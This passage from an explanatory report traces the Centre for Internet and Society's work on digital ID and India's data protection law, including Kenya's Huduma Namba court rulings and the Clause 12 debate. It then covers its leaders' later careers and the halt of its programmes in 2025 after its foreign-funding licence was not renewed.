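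Two of the most important tests in the framework have no verdict. The test of necessity and proportionality requires that the state has a proper goal, that the system helps to achieve it, that no less intrusive method would work equally well, and that the harm to people is not excessive. Bhandari and colleagues thought a country with many people on benefits and many corrupt middlemen might be able to justify a more intrusive ID than a country with few of either.

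That reasoning can also count against an ID, because people who depend on benefits lose most when the system fails to recognise them. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual labour, and many villages have poor internet connections. If fingerprint checks failed for 1% of ten million people collecting food rations, 100,000 could go without. Bhandari and colleagues attributed such failures to the design, because biometric matching always involves some error. They therefore wanted the law to guarantee another way to prove identity, and opposed compulsory enrolment.

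The Centre considered both how likely a harm was and how serious it would be. A well-protected central database of fingerprints may be unlikely to leak, but nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. When Estonia discovered a security flaw in about 750,000 ID cards in 2017, the government could disable the cards' security certificates, but it would have had no equivalent remedy for stolen biometrics.

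### What happened in Kenya

Sinha based his study on documents and spent much of it assessing a bill that Kenya's parliament had not passed. The study is therefore better evidence of gaps in the law than of how the system affected people. He warned that Somalis, Nubians and women could have trouble registering, but found no clear record that the system had excluded anyone.

Kenya's High Court had already ruled on Huduma Namba in early 2020. It allowed the government to collect biometric data but held that storing and processing the data was unconstitutional until Kenya put its new data protection law into effect. Open Government Partnership's *An Evaluation Framework for Digital ID* pointed out that the court's demand for comprehensive regulation resembled one of the framework's tests. The court ruled before the final framework came out, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, though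 it suggests that the framework's creators had picked questions judges would take seriously.

Sinha and the court disagreed about mission creep. The judges thought the system's purposes were already limited to identification and verification. Sinha replied that every ID system does both, so naming these purposes doesn't restrict how the system is used. He had the better argument, because a hospital, a bank and a police officer can all claim to be verifying someone's identity while using the number for quite different purposes.

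The government went ahead with the cards. By September 2021, officials said they had spent 10 billion shillings (about $90 million) and issued more than ten million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. On 14 October 2021, the High Court of Kenya (2021) quashed the decision to roll them out because the government had broken section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which covers assessing a project's effects on people's data. Sinha had criticised the lack of attention to risk but had not discussed section 31.

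The government later changed the name. In January 2023 a minister announced a new digital identity without mentioning Huduma Namba, as Biometric Update's *Is Kenya’s ‘big Huduma Namba thing’ being adapted to digital-only ID* noted. The High Court paused the replacement, Maisha Namba, that December because the government had again failed to carry out an impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The halt ended in August 2024. Court challenges had delayed the national digital ID by years, but Diarra (2026), in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, reported that the rollout was continuing in July 2026 despite objections over data protection.

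### Clause 12 and the state's need for data

Sinha wrote two opinion pieces about the Indian government's draft data protection law for MediaNama in February 2022, near the end of his time as director. CIS republished them on 1 March, and says on its website that the views in such pieces are their authors' own.

Clause 12 of the bill would have let the state process personal data without consent where this was "necessary" for:

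- responding to a medical emergency, an epidemic, a disaster or a breakdown of public order
- providing a service or benefit
- issuing a certificate, licence or permit
- carrying out a law or a court order.

For benefits and licences, the law also had to authorise the state function concerned, but not necessarily the particular use of data.

The exemption had a reasonable justification. The expert committee behind the first draft, led by Justice B.N. Srikrishna, had pointed to the imbalance of power between the state and a person seeking welfare. Someone who needs food rations can hardly refuse the state's terms, so her consent may mean little. A parliamentary committee added that distributing resources for human development was a legitimate state interest, a point Sinha accepted. His former colleague Pranesh Prakash had also told him that European law had an equivalent rule, and that the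 word "necessary" limited what officials could do.

Sinha conceded Prakash's points but still considered Clause 12 one of the most dangerous in the bill. He thought it perverse to respond to people's lack of power by taking away their right to refuse. He also doubted that the word "necessary" would restrain officials much, because the Supreme Court had interpreted it to mean having a "reasonable relation" to a law's purpose. The clause did not require the state to interfere with privacy as little as possible, or to weigh the harm to citizens against the benefit. Two other clauses required proportionality as well as necessity, so the omission of proportionality from Clause 12 is less likely to have been an oversight.

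His second article, also on the Centre's website, applied this to digital health care. In 2021 the government launched a national mission that offered each citizen an optional health ID to link all their medical records. A related plan, the National Health Stack, would connect hospitals, insurers, public agencies and private developers through shared software. Sinha feared that once the state no longer needed consent, it could keep finding new uses for the data.

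Suppose a woman joins a public scheme that pays for tuberculosis treatment. The state needs her diagnosis to pay the clinic, so it can process the record without asking her. A year later, officials want to use the same record to plan a nutrition programme. Nutrition is also a lawful state function, so they can argue that this use is necessary too. A consent rule would require them to get her permission for the new use, while a proportionality rule would require them to consider whether district figures without names would be enough.

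Sinha's argument is incomplete because the Supreme Court's privacy ruling already required the state to act proportionately, and a statute could not cancel a constitutional right by leaving the word out. A court could still have stopped the nutrition programme from using her record, but only if she had found out and sued. A test in the statute would have applied to officials before they used the data.

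### The 2023 Act

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. According to a Centre for Internet and Society paper on health data, an earlier draft had defined health data and treated sensitive personal data as a separate category, but the Act did neither. That left it uncertain what counted as health data in India. Government health policies from the pandemic had relied on the draft's definition. It is unclear whether Sinha's articles affected the Act.

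Sinha's influence on the courts is also hard to establish. The claim that the Supreme Court of India has cited his research appears only in biographies of him, and neither the judgment nor the cited work has been identified.

CIS continued to work on data protection after he left, and in March 2025 it posted comments on the government's proposed rules under the Act. Pallavi Bedi, Kharbanda, Mohandas, Anubha Sinha and Isha Suri wrote the comments. Kharbanda had helped to edit the privacy principles almost eight years earlier. It is not known whether the comments changed the rules.

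## Where did its leaders go, and why did its programmes stop?

Hickok became managing director of the Global Network Initiative in 2022, and Sinha later headed European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups with its secretariat in Brussels. CIS announced the end of its Wikimedia programme in April 2025 and halted all its programmes on 1 May, after the Indian government refused to renew its permission to receive foreign money. The government gave no public reason for the refusal at the time.

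### Hickok and Sinha after CIS

After CIS, Hickok worked as an independent expert and was a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Carnegie lists her as co-author of two 2021 reviews of research on influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway what people believe or do. The June review concluded that these operations can measurably change beliefs and behaviour, but that researchers could not yet answer policymakers' most pressing questions.

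The September review of countermeasures found that fact-checking can reduce the harm from false information, but that researchers knew little about whether other measures worked. This is awkward for regulators, because platforms and governments were already using or considering many of them.

Hickok had left CIS by 24 September 2022 at the latest. On that day, Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Additions to Staff* (2022) called her CIS's former chief operating officer and announced her new post. She already knew the organisation from her time on its board. She also sat on three advisory bodies:

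- the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, which she co-chaired
- the independent advisory committee of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies set up
- the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to remove terrorist content.

All three let outsiders advise the governments or companies that make decisions about online speech. Hickok had done similar work in India.

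Sinha stayed closer to research at first. After leaving CIS in June 2022, he wrote his essays on AI and administrative law during a Mozilla fellowship and contributed to Tech Policy Press. He also ran research at the Policy Data Institute, a feminist group of academics, artists and technical specialists, according to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025). His other publications include a chapter arguing that digital governance in India had legitimised caste discrimination, and a paper on what the EU could learn from Indian ideas about data governance.

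EDRi announced Sinha's appointment on 19 May 2025 and expected him to start in the last quarter of the year. He replaced Claire Fernandez, who had led the organisation for seven years. His duties cover strategy, finances and daily management. EDRi said that the EU's geopolitical ambitions increasingly shaped its digital policy, and that Sinha's perspective would connect EDRi's work to struggles elsewhere. Sinha said he wanted to bring a global view to European debates at a time of "digital authoritarianism, surveillance and control".

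He was still executive director in June 2026, when EDRi published its annual report for 2025 (EDRi, 2026). He opened the report by arguing that the EU had entered an era of deregulation and was weakening digital rights that campaigners had fought hard to win. EDRi had joined more than 500 other groups in opposing this and had adopted a new strategy that took account of the political change.

His task at CIS was almost the reverse. India had no general data protection law while he was director, so he was trying to get safeguards into a bill. The EU has had such a law in force since 2018, and his job now is to stop politicians from weakening existing protections. However, the opening of an annual report is a statement of position and doesn't make a detailed case against any particular change.

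### CIS under Hasan

Tanveer Hasan A K, who was director of CIS by June 2024, had a background in open knowledge rather than privacy or AI. He had managed Access to Knowledge (A2K), CIS's Wikimedia programme, and, according to Krishna, had taught at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, in its centre for Indian languages in higher education. He had also worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, CIS's main Wikimedia funder, where he led international alliances and worked on allocating resources in South Asia.

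CIS's staff page from that month lists 28 people, six of them in A2K. CIS had 36 staff and consultants in 2018–19, but the figures may not be comparable because it is unclear whether the staff page includes every consultant. Many of the people who had shaped the earlier research, including Hickok, Sinha, Prakash, Chattapadhyay, Rathi and Grover, were no longer listed.

Two others, Basu and Tandon, stayed on as non-resident fellows. Basu, who had written much of the 2018 research on AI in government, was working on the geopolitics and constitutionality of new technologies. Tandon was studying women's work in the digital economy and the effect of new technologies on inequality.

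Less than a year before it stopped, CIS was still a working research organisation and still covered its older subjects despite these departures. Mohandas was studying voice technology in Indian languages, and Abhineet Nayyar was tracing the supply of data for AI in Indian health care. Yesha Tshering Paul worked on digital identity, Sinha's former field, and Pallavi Bedi covered data protection. Amrita Sengupta led research and programmes. Isha Suri, an engineer and lawyer, was a research lead whose interests included telecom policy and competition law.

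### How the FCRA works

Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), an Indian non-profit needs a certificate from the Ministry of Home Affairs before it can accept foreign money, and must renew it regularly. The Act prohibits foreign funding for activities "detrimental to the national interest". Since Parliament tightened the Act in 2020, office-bearers have had to give the government their Aadhaar numbers, and the government can stop an organisation from using foreign funds after a "summary enquiry".

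An organisation can lose its foreign funding if the ministry suspends, cancels or refuses to renew its registration. Suspension can also block money that has already arrived. In February 2023, the ministry suspended the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New Delhi. That froze more than ₹220 million of its foreign funds, according to Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s FCRA registration* (2024).

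An organisation that loses its certificate can legally stay open, take donations from within India, publish research and lobby officials. Whether it can carry on depends on how much of its budget comes from abroad.

The last figures the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published show that it was badly exposed to a loss of foreign funding. In 2018–19, three American donors (the Wikimedia Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Partnership on AI) gave it ₹13.5 million, about half of the grants in its annual report. Without them, it would have had ₹13.2 million to cover a pay bill of up to ₹29 million. Some of the remaining donors were foreign too, so its exposure was even greater. CIS's finances may have changed by 2025, but it was still doing work for foreign funders. That March, it published a study, sponsored by the American Mozilla Foundation, of open-source software in Indian government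 services.

### How the programmes stopped

The first sign of trouble came when the Wikimedia Foundation's volunteer conference committee rejected a request from Maithili-language Wikipedia editors to fund a South Asian meeting in Nepal in 2026. One reason it gave was uncertainty over a related Indian conference after the "recently rejected FCRA license for CIS". Pankaj Sharma, one of the applicants, quoted the decision in a 2026 mailing-list exchange with Santhosh and others. A link in the exchange dates the decision to 19 March 2025, so people at the foundation knew about the licence rejection almost three weeks before its formal statement.

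On 7 April the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had cancelled its grant to CIS for WikiConference India, due to take place in Kochi that September, citing "recent regulatory changes in India". Two days later CIS announced a halt to its Access to Knowledge programme (A2K). Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2025) reported both announcements in *India cut off from Wiki money*, written for The Signpost, a newspaper by Wikipedia volunteers. They explained that CIS had lost its FCRA certificate and could no longer receive the foundation's grants.

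The Wikimedia Foundation began funding CIS's work in 2012, with ₹11 million (about $200,000) for the first year. A2K trained editors across India and answered their requests for support, much as a national chapter would. India's own chapter had lost its official recognition in 2019, so the halt left the country without a major Wikimedia programme, although only two countries have more active editors on the English Wikipedia.

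A2K was still planning new work before the halt. Its January 2025 newsletter covered a study of how Indian contributors used Wikipedia's mobile apps, a leadership course for women, and plans for an app for reading Wikisource, an online library. Its strategic plan ran until 2027. When CIS announced the halt, it said the team was "actively exploring possible solutions".

It had found none by 1 May, when CIS stopped all its programmes. The Sunil Abraham Project takes that date from a banner on CIS's website, which gave regulatory changes as the reason. The loss of the certificate is the obvious explanation, given how much CIS depended on foreign grants, but "regulatory changes" could mean either that the government had introduced a rule CIS couldn't meet or that CIS had lost its permission.

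The ministry's reasons for refusing the renewal are also unclear, and Bluerasberry and colleagues found no public information about them. They discussed the decision alongside other disputes over Wikipedia in India. The news agency Asian News International was suing the Wikimedia Foundation, and in February 2025 police in Maharashtra had accused Wikipedia of disparaging Sambhaji, a 17th-century Hindu king. Both disputes were about what Wikipedia's volunteers had written, which CIS did not control, and there is no evidence that either affected the ministry's decision. CIS had also criticised government bills, but that doesn't establish a motive.

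When the ministry cancelled the Centre for Policy Research's FCRA registration in January 2024, it cited the think tank's reports on "current affairs programmes" as a breach of the Act. The Centre for Policy Research (2024) called the basis for the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate". Outsiders can compare the ministry's reason with the law and with what the think tank published, but they can't do this for CIS because there is no stated reason.

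### The dispute over the law

The government's general defence of the FCRA is that organisations taking foreign money can reasonably be expected to comply with the law. It said the 2020 amendments would make the use of that money more transparent. Indian intelligence officials have also claimed in a report that foreign-funded groups were holding back economic growth by opposing development projects.

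Some past decisions fit the idea that this is mainly about paperwork. In 2012 the ministry cancelled the registrations of several leading educational institutions, including Jawaharlal Nehru University and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, saying they had not kept proper accounts of foreign funds. These were public institutions, not campaign groups, so losing a registration does not in itself prove that the government wanted to silence someone.

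Other decisions support the critics. The ministry cancelled Greenpeace India's registration in 2015, saying it had harmed the public interest and the country's economic interest, which are much broader grounds than faulty accounts. Amnesty International closed its Indian offices in 2020 after the government froze its bank accounts. CIVICUS Monitor's *India* (2025), from an international alliance that tracks civil liberties, accused the authorities of using the FCRA to block funding for non-profits and human rights defenders, and rated the country's civic space "repressed".

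The critics' best argument is that officials have too much discretion. A phrase such as "national interest" can cover almost any work that displeases a ministry, and an organisation that must keep renewing its certificate has reason to be careful about what it publishes. This would be a problem even if officials had treated CIS fairly, because other groups would not know which of its activities, if any, had led to its loss of funding.

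The ministry tightened the rules on 22 June 2026, adopting amendments that give it sweeping new powers over how foreign-funded non-profits are managed and led, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2026). The *Enabling Environment Snapshot* (2026), a review of conditions for Indian civil society between April and June, also described growing pressure on such groups, though it reported some relief from court decisions and partnerships with state governments.

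A separate bill, introduced on 25 March 2026, would let the government take over the assets of organisations whose registration it had cancelled. The government put the bill on hold within days as opposition parties prepared to protest, according to *FCRA 2026 put on hold*, a post to an online discussion group. These measures came a year after what happened to CIS, so they can't explain it, but the new rules would apply to CIS if it regained permission to receive foreign money.

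### What is left of CIS

In April 2025, during its last weeks, the Centre for Internet and Society published six new pieces on its website, compared with ten in the previous three months. The largest was a study of the risks of using digital financial services. It drew on a survey of 3,784 users, 18 interviews and seven focus groups, and paid particular attention to groups such as disabled, transgender and elderly people. Other pieces covered online advertising law, misinformation during the pandemic and the power of large technology companies.

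Sengupta wrote one of the six in April 2016, nine years before publishing it. It was about Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to offer free access to a limited set of websites. She warned readers that many of its figures were out of date, and said she was publishing it because of the tenth anniversary of the scheme's planned launch.

On 31 May, a month after the halt, Chetna V M and Chiara Furtado published the latest item, a brief on social protection for people who work through apps. They argued that existing schemes left some workers out and gave others too little, and they examined the tension between such schemes and demands for full labour rights. The brief continued CIS's earlier research on drivers, delivery workers and domestic workers. It may well have been finished before the halt, so it isn't evidence that research had resumed.

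In April 2026 the Sunil Abraham Project still described the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) as an existing non-profit whose programmes had stopped. CIS's founding documents set out a separate procedure for dissolving the organisation. Its website still has an address in Bengaluru and an appeal for donations to a long-term institutional fund. Indian donors could in principle pay for a smaller CIS without an FCRA certificate.

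Some of the Wikimedia work has moved to the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, a technical university. Pavan Santhosh Surampudi led A2K in 2024, and by spring 2026 a Pavan Santhosh, almost certainly the same person, was a programme manager at the institute. Santhosh wrote that an "Open Knowledge Initiatives" team had joined the institute and was working with Indian-language Wikimedia communities. The institute was also supporting WikiConference India 2026, a successor to the meeting that CIS had been unable to hold. According to Sharma, the institute had asked the Wikimedia Foundation for $207,000 for it and about $88,000 for a second conference.

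Sharma then said that CIS "is now" the Hyderabad institute and that the two had the same board members. Santhosh's reply did not mention CIS, and nobody else in the exchange confirmed the claim. The institute was an established university long before CIS lost its certificate, so it can't simply be CIS under a new name. Some staff and projects more plausibly moved there, and Santhosh described only Wikimedia and other open-knowledge work, not CIS's research on privacy, AI or labour.
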